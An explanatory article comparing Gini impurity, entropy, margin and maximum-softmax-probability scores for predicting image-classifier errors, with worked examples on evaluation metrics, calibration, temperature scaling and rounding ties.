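# Gini impurity and softmax uncertainty as predictors of image-classifier errors

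## Output probabilities, and the two uses made of them

An image classifier, today nearly always a neural network, assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "stop sign", and produces a probability for every class on the list. Its answer is wrong more often when the probability is spread over several classes than when nearly all of it is on one, so engineers can use the spread to guess which answers are errors before anyone has checked them. The usual measures of spread are Gini impurity (one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities), entropy, the gap between the two largest probabilities and, simplest of all, one minus the largest probability. These measures require no extra training and almost no computation.

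### From image to answer

A neural network turns the pixel values of an image into other numbers, layer by layer, using weights that it acquired in training. The last layer yields one number per class, the logit. Logits can be negative or positive and of any size, so they are awkward to read. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, and the sum runs over all the classes.

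Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and fox, and gives a photograph the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to about 11.21. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the softmax probabilities 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, here cat. That probability is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and the simplest uncertainty score is one minus the MSP, here 0.34.

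Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. The exponential makes the output very sensitive to those differences. If the cat logit rises from 2.0 to 3.0, the probability of cat goes from 0.66 to 0.84, and at 5.0 it reaches 0.97. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes many of classifiers' confident wrong answers to this sensitivity.

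Softmax outputs are positive and sum to one, so they have the mathematical form of probabilities, but they don't necessarily match how often a classifier is right. For some classifiers, about two in three answers with an MSP of 0.66 are right, but for others the share is higher or lower.

### Finding errors, and withholding answers

Checking whether a classifier's answer is right is expensive because a person has to look at the image and record its true class. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of millions of pictures in more than 20,000 categories, which took over 49,000 workers from 167 countries about nine years to label. A team testing a classifier on new images usually has many more than it can afford to label, and it learns most from the ones the classifier gets wrong. Test prioritization aims to put those images early in the labelling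 order. The team runs the classifier on all the images, which costs little compared with human labelling, sorts them by uncertainty, and labels them starting with the most uncertain until the money runs out.

A classifier in service poses a different problem, because no label is available when someone must decide whether to act on its answer. Commonly, the system accepts answers whose confidence is above a threshold and leaves the rest to a person or another instrument. Withholding an answer has drawbacks too. *Learning with Rejection* mentions additional medical tests and the routing of a caller from an automated telephone system to a human representative, burdens that are often easier to bear than a wrong answer. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) write that current vision systems accept confident predictions automatically, so confident errors go unnoticed.

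Both uses rank inputs by the classifier's uncertainty. A tester checks the most uncertain inputs first to find errors, while an operator accepts the most confident answers to avoid them. Both uses fail when the classifier gives a wrong answer a probability close to one, because the tester runs out of budget before reaching it and the operator accepts it.

### A short history

The operator's problem is much the older of the two. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters blurred by worn type or equipment noise. Such a machine could reject a character instead of naming it, and Chow looked for the design with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error and rejection rates.

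In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018), Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv credit Cordella and colleagues with first proposing, in 1995, to use a neural network's own output values to decide when to reject an input, that is, decline to classify it. The name "selective classification" for classification with a reject option dates from El-Yaniv and Wiener's *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), which analysed the trade-off between answering more often and answering more accurately. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied selective classification to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Their algorithm takes a tolerable error rate from the user and finds a threshold that meets it with high confidence.

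Hendrycks and Gimpel had meanwhile made error detection a standard research task. They measured how well the MSP of each test image separated right answers from wrong ones, and offered the result as a baseline for later methods. Ten years later, Shin and Kim still call MSP the canonical baseline for predicting a classifier's failures.

Software testers had long sorted the tests of ordinary programs by how much of the code each one exercises, and researchers adapted the idea to neural networks by counting the artificial neurons that an image activates. Feng and colleagues proposed ignoring the inside of the network and sorting images by the Gini impurity of its output. Their approach was similar to those in the rejection literature, but the two fields use different vocabulary. For example, "coverage" means the share of the code or neurons exercised in software testing, but the share of answers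 accepted in selective classification. The word has the second meaning from here on.

### Calibration is different from ranking

A classifier is calibrated when its stated confidence agrees with its record. The usual illustration comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, we expect 80 to be right. To check this on real data they sort answers into bins by confidence and compare, in each bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram, and a calibrated classifier gives the diagonal. The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

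ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

If 60 of 100 answers fall in a bin with average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and the other 40 in a bin with average confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.60, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network from the 1990s with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The older network was less accurate, but its average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer network's average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out images. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that this does not change the classifier's accuracy, because the largest logit stays the largest.

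Calibration does not determine whether the scores can pick out errors. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.8 for every image is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for finding errors because every image gets the same value. Another classifier with the same accuracy might report 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.98 whenever it is wrong. All its answers fall in one bin with average confidence 0.988, so its ECE is poor, at about 0.19, but a threshold of 0.985 separates every error from every right answer.

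On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that wrong answers had an average maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 80%. Anyone who read that figure as the chance of being right would be badly misled. But right answers had even higher values, and the MSP separated the two groups well.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) conclude in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that selecting or filtering answers requires a good ranking but no calibration. An operator who wants to withhold 20% of answers, or to let at most 5% errors through, can find the cut-off on a labelled validation set even if the scores are not accurate probabilities. This seems right for both uses described above, as long as the images in service resemble the validation set. Calibration matters when a person or another program treats the score as a probability, for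 instance when a doctor sees "80%" beside a diagnosis. Some common measures, such as the Brier score (the squared distance between the class probabilities and the true answer) and the negative log-likelihood, depend on both ranking and calibration, so an improvement in either measure does not necessarily mean that errors have become easier to find.

### Measuring a ranking: AUROC and APFD

The table lists ten images, with the most uncertain at the top, to show how the measures of ranking work. The classifier gets three of the ten wrong, so the error share, e, is 0.3.

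| Position | MSP | One minus MSP | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | right |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.48 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | right |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | right |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.22 | right |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.09 | wrong |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.06 | right |
| 9 | 0.97 | 0.03 | right |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | right |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the standard measure in work on error detection. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right answer. With three errors and seven right answers, there are 21 pairs to compare. The error at position 1 ranks above all seven right answers, the one at position 3 above six, and the one at position 7 above three. So 16 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 16/21, or about 0.76. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random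 one about 0.5.

Testers use APFD, the average percentage of faults detected. Plot the share of errors found against the share of images labelled, and APFD is the area under the line. For n images with k errors at positions o₁ to oₖ, the formula is:

APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + oₖ)/(kn) + 1/(2n)

Here the positions are 1, 3 and 7, which sum to 11, so APFD = 1 − 11/30 + 1/20 = 0.683.

The two numbers look unrelated, but each fixes the other once the error share is known. Consider what the sum of the error positions contains. If all k errors stood at the top, their positions would sum to k(k + 1)/2. Every right answer that stands above an error pushes that error down by one place. So the actual sum is k(k + 1)/2 plus the number of pairs in the wrong order, and by the definition of AUROC that number is (1 − AUROC) × k(n − k). Put this sum into the APFD formula, write e for k/n, and the terms in 1/(2n)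 cancel:

APFD = 1 − e/2 − (1 − e)(1 − AUROC) = e/2 + (1 − e) × AUROC

For the ten images this gives 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.762 = 0.683, as before.

APFD therefore always lies between e/2 and 1 − e/2. With 30% errors, even a perfect ordering scores only 0.85, because a tester can't find all the errors with the first label. Since the maximum is usually well below 1, Feng and colleagues rescaled their values so that the worst possible ordering scores 0 and the best scores 1. This rescaling subtracts e/2 from APFD and divides the result by 1 − e, which gives exactly AUROC. A rescaled APFD of 0.95 in a testing paper and an AUROC of 95% in an error-detection paper are therefore the same result, although the two literatures have mostly reported them separately. Unscaled APFD values need more care, because they change with the error share even when the ranking is no better or worse.

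Many images can have an MSP that the computer stores as exactly 1, and no score can order these tied images. AUROC counts a tied pair as half, while APFD depends on how the sorting program breaks the tie, so the identity then holds only on average over random tie-breaking.

AUROC is also a poor guide to how many false alarms a tester or operator will meet, so Hendrycks and Gimpel added the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). It tracks the share of flagged answers that are wrong as more answers are flagged to catch more of the errors. On CIFAR-10, where about 5% of the answers were wrong, MSP reached an AUROC of 93% but an AUPR of only 43% for detecting errors. Random flagging would have given an AUPR of about 5%. MSP therefore ranked errors far better than chance, but many of the answers it flagged were correct.

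### Measuring what gets through: the risk-coverage family

When an operator sets a confidence threshold, coverage is the share of answers that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Selective risk can also use other definitions of error, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends where classes are very unequal in size or the task is to label single pixels. Moving the threshold through all its values traces the risk-coverage curve. Geifman and colleagues give a typical curve for a CIFAR-100 classifier with MSP as the confidence score. The risk was about 0.29 with every answer accepted and about 0.06 with the less confident half withheld. An ideal ordering would have produced no errors up to a coverage of 0.71.

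AURC, the area under this curve, is the selective risk averaged over all thresholds, and lower is better. In the ten-image list, accepting answers in order from most to least confident gives risks of 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 1/7, 2/8, 2/9 and 3/10, which average 0.153. No ordering can bring the average to zero, because full coverage includes all three errors. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract the AURC of the ideal ordering, which for a large test set with error rate e is close to e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e), and call the remainder excess AURC. For the ten images, the ideal value, computed directly, is 0.065, and the excess is 0.088.

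The subtraction only partly removes the effect of the classifier's accuracy, although they meant it to allow comparison between problems, and Jaeger and colleagues likewise describe it as removing that effect. A score made of random numbers has an expected AURC equal to the error rate, e, so its excess is −(1 − e) ln(1 − e). This is 0.05 for a classifier with 5% errors and 0.25 for one with 30%, although the two scores are equally worthless. Excess AURC is therefore safe for comparing scores on one classifier, but doubtful for comparing them across classifiers of different accuracy.

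Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, raise another objection, about how AURC weights confident mistakes. When few answers have been accepted, a single error is a large fraction of them, all if one has been accepted and half if two have. That fraction shrinks as more answers are accepted, but AURC averages over all thresholds, so an error near the confident end adds the large early fractions as well as the small later ones. In the ten-image list, moving the wrong answer at position 7 to position 10, the most confident position, would raise AURC from 0.153 to 0.337, although only three of the 21 pairs would change order.

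Their replacement is AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. It divides the accepted errors by the number of all images, where selective risk divides by the number accepted. The result is the share of all images that are both wrong and accepted, averaged over thresholds:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × e(1 − e) + e²/2

The score for the ten images is 0.095, and it rises to 0.125 if that one error moves to the confident end. The formula can also be rewritten as e × (1 − APFD), which links it back to software testing. This works because the errors a tester has not reached when the budget runs out are the same errors an operator would accept with a threshold at that point in the sorted list.

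Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image sets by both AURC and AUGRC, and the top three differed between the two measures on five of the sets. On CIFAR-10 they compared a system trained with an added option to abstain with one that averages many runs with random parts of the network switched off. The system with the abstain option was more accurate and ranked its errors better, yet it scored worse on AURC. Much of the difference came from a few very confident failures out of 446, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. This is a strong reason to distrust AURC on test sets with careless labels. AURC's heavy weight on confident errors is easier to defend when the labels are sound, because those errors matter most to an operator who accepts only the most confident quarter of answers. Researchers have not settled on one measure, and Shin and Kim use excess AURC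 as their main measure but also report AUGRC.

Jaeger and colleagues had recommended AURC because it avoids a problem with AUROC, which AUGRC also avoids. AUROC takes the classifier's errors as given, so a method that changes how the classifier trains can add errors that are easy to spot, which raises AUROC even though the system gets worse. This problem doesn't arise when the scores being compared all come from the same output probabilities, as Gini, entropy, margin and MSP do for any one trained classifier, because the classifier's answers and errors are then the same for every score. In that case AUROC, APFD and AUGRC must rank the scores in the same order, while AURC and AUPR can each give a different one.

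## How the scores are computed and where their rankings differ

All four scores start from the class probabilities of one image. Write p₁ for the largest of the C probabilities, p₂ for the second largest, and so on. The formulas are then:

- One minus MSP: u = 1 − p₁
- Gini score: G = 1 − Σ pᵢ²
- Entropy score: H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where a class with probability zero adds nothing
- Margin score: M = 1 − (p₁ − p₂)

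For the photograph with probabilities 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for fox, u is 0.34, G is 0.50, H is 0.85 and M is 0.58. These values are on different scales, but a tester who sorts images by a score needs only the resulting order. Two scores therefore rank images identically if one always rises when the other does.

The scores' names vary between papers. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, call one minus MSP "Vanilla Softmax" and base the margin score on their "prediction-confidence score". Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, offer two versions of a test for whether to trust an answer. The alpha version compares G/(1 − G) with a threshold, and the beta version compares u/(1 − u) with one. Each ratio increases with its score, so the alpha version ranks images exactly as Gini does and the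 beta version exactly as MSP does.

All four scores are zero when one class has all the probability. Feng and colleagues prove that Gini has a single maximum, where all classes are equally probable, and Weiss and Tonella show the same for one minus MSP. Entropy also has this property, but the margin score reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the top two classes tie, even if every other class has a probability of zero.

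### Gini as the chance that two draws differ

Feng and colleagues explain the Gini score with bags of shapes. Someone draws a shape from a bag, puts it back and draws again. The Gini score is the probability that the two shapes differ. If the bag holds half triangles and half circles, the shapes match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so the score is 0.5. With 90% triangles and 10% circles, they match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the score is 0.18.

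For a classifier, the bag contains class labels in the proportions of the softmax output. The first draw gives class i with probability pᵢ, and the second then gives a different class with probability 1 − pᵢ. Summing pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the classes gives 1 − Σ pᵢ². Granese and colleagues treat one draw as the true class and the other as a guess, so Gini is the chance of a wrong answer if the image were labelled at random from the classifier's output. They also use Gini to derive bounds on the real chance of error.

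A classifier always answers with the most probable class rather than guessing at random. If its probabilities were exact, that answer would be wrong with probability u. Gini is never smaller than u, because Σ pᵢ² can't exceed p₁. For the cat photograph, the random guess would be wrong half the time and the classifier's answer about a third of the time. Gini therefore overstates the error rate of a perfectly calibrated classifier, but this is harmless if only the order of the images matters.

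### A common family of entropies

Three of the four scores come from one definition. Suppose a forecaster must commit to a forecast before someone draws the true class from the distribution p, and then pays a penalty that depends on how bad the forecast was. The generalized entropy of p is the lowest average penalty the forecaster can achieve. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) lists the results for three standard penalties:

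| Penalty | Generalized entropy |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic loss: minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class | Entropy score |
| Brier loss: squared distance between the forecast and the outcome | Gini score |
| Zero-one loss: 1 for naming the wrong class, 0 for the right one | One minus MSP |

For the Brier score, the best forecast is p itself. If class i is the true class, the penalty is (1 − pᵢ)² plus the squares of the other probabilities, which equals 1 − 2pᵢ + Σ pⱼ². Averaging this over the classes, weighted by their probabilities, gives 1 − Σ pⱼ².

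The number of wrong answers is the sum of the zero-one losses, so one minus MSP matches error detection more directly than the other scores in the family. This reasoning holds only if the probabilities are exact, which they usually aren't.

With three classes, each possible output is a point in a triangle whose corners represent complete certainty. Grünwald and Dawid draw the contours of all three entropies on this triangle in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*. Outputs with equal Gini scores lie on circles around the centre, and outputs with equal MSP lie on straight lines parallel to the sides. Where a circle crosses a line, the two scores can rank neighbouring outputs in opposite orders.

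The margin score is not a generalized entropy. The generalized entropy of the average of two distributions is never below the average of their entropies, because a forecaster who doesn't know which distribution applies can't do better, on average, than one who does. But the outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both have a margin score of 1, while their average, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), has a margin score of 0.75.

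The three scores can also be compared through the Rényi entropy of order α, ln(Σ pᵢ^α)/(1 − α). According to *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025), it tends to Shannon entropy as α approaches 1 and to −ln p₁ as α goes to infinity. At order 2 it is −ln Σ pᵢ², which rises with Gini. Orders 1, 2 and infinity therefore rank images as entropy, Gini and MSP do, respectively. Higher orders give less weight to small probabilities, so Gini falls between entropy, which gives weight to a long tail of unlikely classes, and MSP, which ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The related Tsallis family also contains entropy and Gini (halved, in the convention of *MANO* (2024)).

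### Where the rankings agree, and where they part

Feng and colleagues illustrate their method with four images and three classes. They give only the Gini scores, and the other columns follow from the formulas.

| Image | Output | Gini | One minus MSP | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.62 | 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.8 |
| B | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.34 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.3 |
| C | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.54 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.7 |
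| D | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.64 | 0.6 | 1.05 | 1.0 |

Every score, including Gini, ranks the images D, A, C, B. The example shows how prioritization works, but it gives no reason to prefer Gini to just using the largest probability.

Two outputs with four classes do separate the scores:

| Image | Output | Gini | One minus MSP | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
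| F | (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.63 | 0.45 | 1.18 | 0.6 |

MSP and margin rank image E first for labelling, because the classifier splits its probability about evenly between two classes. Gini and entropy rank image F first, because almost half of its probability is spread over three other classes. If the probabilities were exact, the classifier would be wrong 50% of the time on images like E and 45% of the time on images like F, so MSP would rank these two correctly. With a real classifier, the right order depends on whether spread-out probability helps predict errors beyond what p₁ already predicts, which only experiments can show.

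Gini and entropy can rank images differently, although Feng and colleagues describe them as almost equivalent. Suppose a classifier with eleven classes gives one image probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 on two classes and 0 on the other nine, and gives a second image 0.8 on one class and 0.02 on each of the other ten. The Gini scores are 0.48 and 0.36, so Gini ranks the first image as more uncertain. The entropies are 0.67 and 0.96, so entropy ranks the second as more uncertain. MSP and margin give the same order as Gini in this example.

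MSP and margin also rank outputs differently. The output (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) has a higher margin score than (0.45, 0.2, 0.2, 0.15), at 1.0 against 0.75, but a lower value of one minus MSP, at 0.50 against 0.55. So with enough classes, no two of the four scores always give the same ranking.

With only two classes, however, all of them are. The output is then (1 − u, u), with u at most one half, and the scores become:

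- G = 1 − (1 − u)² − u² = 2u(1 − u)
- H = −u ln u − (1 − u) ln(1 − u)
- M = 1 − (1 − 2u) = 2u

Each of these rises steadily as u goes from 0 to one half, so each gives the same order as u, and a benchmark with two classes can't help anyone choose between the scores. Weiss and Tonella included such a case, a text classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. All four scores had an APFD of 73.52% on ordinary reviews and 68.93% on a set that also contained corrupted ones.

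### Confident answers

The disagreements shrink as the classifier becomes more confident, and for Gini and MSP it is possible to work out how fast. Fix u, with u at most one half. The predicted class has probability 1 − u, and the other C − 1 classes share the remaining u. The Gini score is then

G = 1 − (1 − u)² − S = 2u − u² − S

where S is the sum of the squared probabilities of the rivals. S is largest when one rival has all of u, which gives S = u². (If u were above one half, that rival would itself be the predicted class, which is why the derivation stops there.) S is smallest when the rivals share u equally, each with u/(C − 1), which gives S = u²/(C − 1). Putting in these two values gives the bounds:

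2u − 2u² ≤ G ≤ 2u − u² × C/(C − 1)

With C = 2, the two sides are equal, which gives the two-class result. With more classes, they differ by less than u², so the gap is tiny when u is small. For ten classes, Gini can range from 0.48 to 0.62 when the MSP is 0.6, but only from 0.0198 to 0.0199 when the MSP is 0.99.

Switching from MSP to Gini can therefore reverse the order of an image with an MSP of 0.99 and a less confident image only if the second image's MSP is above about 0.98995. But with ten classes, an image with an MSP of 0.6 and its remaining probability well spread out can rank as more uncertain under Gini than an image with an MSP of 0.5 and the other 0.5 on a single class. The two rankings can differ substantially only on images about which the classifier is clearly unsure, and both scores already place these near the front of the queue.

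The other two scores agree less closely with MSP on confident predictions. The margin score equals u + p₂, and p₂ can be anything from u/(C − 1) to u, so the margin score can vary by a factor of nearly two for the same MSP. An image with 0.99 on one class and 0.01 on another has a margin score of 0.020. An image with 0.985 on one class and the remaining 0.015 spread evenly over nine others has a margin score of 0.017. Its MSP is also lower, so MSP and the margin score rank these two images in opposite order of uncertainty. The entropy ranking approaches the MSP ranking as u goes to zero, but slowly. With ten classes and an MSP of 0.99, entropy ranges from 0.056 to 0.078.

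All four scores go to zero together, however. At an MSP of 0.999, Gini and margin are at most 0.002, and with ten classes entropy is at most about 0.010, out of a maximum of about 2.3. A wrong answer given with that much confidence ranks among the safest in the set under every score, so switching scores doesn't help detect it.

### Temperature can change the order

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that raising T spreads out each image's class probabilities in a way that increases entropy and most other reasonable measures of uncertainty. This does not guarantee that the images keep the same order. However, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, write that temperature scaling improves calibration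 without changing the ranking of images by MSP, and *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (2024) makes the same claim.

The claim is false for three or more classes. Let dⱼ be the distance in logits by which rival j trails the predicted class. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the largest exponential gives

MSP = 1/(1 + s), with s = Σ exp(−dⱼ/T)

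where the sum runs over the rivals. Consider a classifier with six classes and two images. On one image a single rival is 1.0 logit behind and the other four are so far behind that they add practically nothing. On the other image all five rivals are 2.5 logits behind.

| | s at T = 1 | MSP at T = 1 | s at T = 0.5 | MSP at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rival, 1.0 behind | 0.368 | 0.731 | 0.135 | 0.881 |
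| Five rivals, 2.5 behind | 0.410 | 0.709 | 0.034 | 0.967 |

At T = 1 the classifier is more confident about the image with one close rival, but at T = 0.5 it is more confident about the image with five distant ones. Lowering T raises both MSPs, but it raises the second image's MSP more. The order changes at T = 1.5/ln 5, or about 0.93, so a small reduction from T = 1 is enough to reverse this pair. The two images' Gini scores also change order between T = 1 and T = 0.5.

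*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives another counterexample, with four classes, in which three images are ranked in a different order at each of the temperatures 0.3, 1 and 3.

At a very low temperature, the closest rival dominates the sum in the formula for s, so MSP ranks images by the gap between the top two logits. At a very high temperature, exp(−dⱼ/T) is close to 1 − dⱼ/T, so MSP ranks images by the average gap between the top logit and the rest. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses a similar expansion to explain why raising the temperature beyond a certain point stops making a difference. With two classes there is only one rival, and therefore only one gap, so temperature cannot change the ranking. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) includes a proof of the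 two-class case.

Some other calibration methods preserve the order. Isotonic regression, for example, applies a non-decreasing function to the MSP, so it can create ties but can't reverse the order of two images. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) distinguish such methods from temperature scaling, which acts on the logits and can change the ranking. They warn against histogram binning, which gives all scores in an interval the same value and so makes the order within each interval arbitrary.

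In practice, temperature scaling usually changes the ranking only slightly. Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on CIFAR-100 and found that it greatly improved calibration but left excess AURC largely unchanged. Tuning the temperature specifically for ranking may help more. A comparison of scores should state the temperature. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026), for example, reports AURC separately for raw and temperature-scaled outputs.

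### Rounding and ties at exactly one

The formulas assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. The largest number below 1 that the common 32-bit format can hold is about 0.99999994. When the predicted class leads its rivals by more than about 17 logits, its probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The same rounding happens at a lead of about 8 logits in the standard 16-bit format and about 37 in the 64-bit format.

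Jaeger and colleagues found the problem during FD-Shifts, their large comparison of confidence scores, when they stored logits in 16 bits to save disk space. The ranking by MSP became much worse, and it was still degraded when they returned to 32 bits. The table gives the AUROC of MSP for some of their classifiers, with the share of outputs that rounded to one in brackets. A vision transformer (ViT) processes an image as a sequence of patches, while older convolutional networks (CNNs) slide small filters over it. BREEDS consists of ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes.

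| Classifier and images | 16-bit | 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 69.3 (92%) | 85.9 (82%) | 94.9 (1.9%) |
| ViT, BREEDS | 72.7 (80%) | 88.9 (53%) | 94.4 (0.4%) |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 79.3 (69%) | 90.1 (30%) | 90.3 (0%) |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 92.0 (42%) | 93.7 (1.5%) | 93.7 (0%) |

The vision transformer classified 98.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At 32-bit precision, more than four fifths of its predictions had an MSP of exactly 1, so MSP can't rank those images against one another.

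The gain of nine points between 32 and 64 bits comes almost entirely from differences between probabilities that all exceed 0.9999999. Surprisingly, such small differences evidently help predict errors. A confident mistake may therefore have a score very close to zero and still rank as less certain than most correct answers. Ties matter less when they include few errors. In the CIFAR-100 row, for example, 30% of the outputs rounded to one, with a loss of only 0.2 points.

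Rounding can also distort a comparison between scores. When p₁ is close to 1, computing Gini as 1 − Σ pᵢ² loses small differences, just as computing 1 − p₁ does. Entropy is less affected because the computer stores the tiny probabilities of the other classes accurately, and their terms still contribute to the sum when p₁ rounds to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, entropy could therefore predict errors better than MSP on a very confident network purely because of rounding.

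Granese and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 the beta version of DOCTOR had an AUROC of 68.5%, while plain MSP had 93.8%. The two scores rank images identically in exact arithmetic, so the difference can only come from the computation, either from rounding or from the range of thresholds the researchers tried.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before the softmax, or applying temperature scaling first. Conversion is the safer choice, because a new temperature can itself reorder the images. A third option is to avoid subtracting from 1 at all. With T = 1, and with each sum running over the rivals only:

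- s = Σ exp(−dⱼ), and pⱼ = exp(−dⱼ)/(1 + s) for each rival
- u = s/(1 + s)
- G = 2u − u² − Σ pⱼ²
- H = ln(1 + s) + Σ pⱼdⱼ
- M = u + p₂

Even 32-bit numbers can represent values of s down to about 10⁻³⁸, which corresponds to a lead of about 87 logits, so ties at zero almost never occur. Sorting by s gives exactly the MSP order. If only the probabilities are available, summing the other classes' probabilities gives a more accurate value of u than subtracting the largest probability from 1.

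### Computing cost

Once the classifier has produced its output, computing one minus MSP requires finding the largest of C numbers, and the margin score requires finding the largest two. Gini requires C multiplications, and entropy requires C logarithms. Feng and colleagues preferred Gini to entropy partly because Gini avoids logarithms, and they measured that prioritizing the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, took 0.45 seconds. But entropy requires only 100,000 logarithms for that set, which an ordinary processor can compute in a few milliseconds.

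Weiss and Tonella timed all four scores, and each took one second on MNIST, two on a set of clothing pictures and three on CIFAR-10. Running the classifier took up nearly all of that time. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly (200 times in their tests) with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary, took 221 seconds on MNIST. Speed is a good reason to try the four simple scores before more elaborate methods, but it doesn't help in choosing among the four.

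## What theory shows about output spread and error

If softmax outputs were the true class probabilities, one minus MSP would be the best possible predictor of errors. Training moves the outputs towards the true probabilities but usually leaves them somewhat inaccurate. Theory gives few guarantees for the outputs of real classifiers, so choosing between scores requires experiments.

### Why training produces something like probabilities

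For a given image, the true probability qᵢ of class i is the share of images looking exactly like it that belong to class i. Most photographs have one class with a true probability close to 1, but a smudged digit might be a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 9 with probability 0.3.

Classifiers usually learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which for each training image is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class. For images with true probabilities q, the average loss is

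−Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy of the true probabilities, which the network can't change. KL(q‖p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), measured in nats. It is zero when the output equals the true probabilities and positive otherwise, so the average loss is lowest when p = q. For the smudged digit, the average loss is 0.61 for an output of 0.7 and 0.3, and 1.39 for an overconfident output of 0.99 and 0.01. This is why Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, treat softmax outputs trained with this loss as estimates of the class probabilities.

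The argument assumes unlimited labelled copies of each image, but a training set usually contains each image once, with one label. On those images alone, the loss is lowest when the labelled class gets a probability of 1, however ambiguous the image is. A network that already classifies every training image correctly can keep reducing its training loss by scaling up all its logits, which changes none of its predictions. This can push average confidence well above accuracy, a gap that Guo and colleagues found in their 110-layer network. A network that is too small may have no setting of its weights that reproduces the true probabilities. The true probabilities can also change after training, for example when a hospital buys a different scanner.

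### The best rule for withholding answers

Let r be the chance that the classifier's answer to an image is wrong. If it answers with class k, then r = 1 − q_k. When the output equals the true probabilities, k is the most probable class and q_k = p₁, so r equals one minus MSP (u = 1 − p₁).

If an operator accepts a fixed share of the answers, the expected number of accepted errors is the sum of r over the accepted images. Swapping an accepted image with r = 0.3 for a withheld one with r = 0.1 lowers that number by 0.2. The operator therefore minimizes expected accepted errors by accepting the images with the lowest r. When r = u, this means accepting every answer whose MSP is above some threshold. By the same reasoning, a tester can expect to find the most errors by labelling the images with the highest r first.

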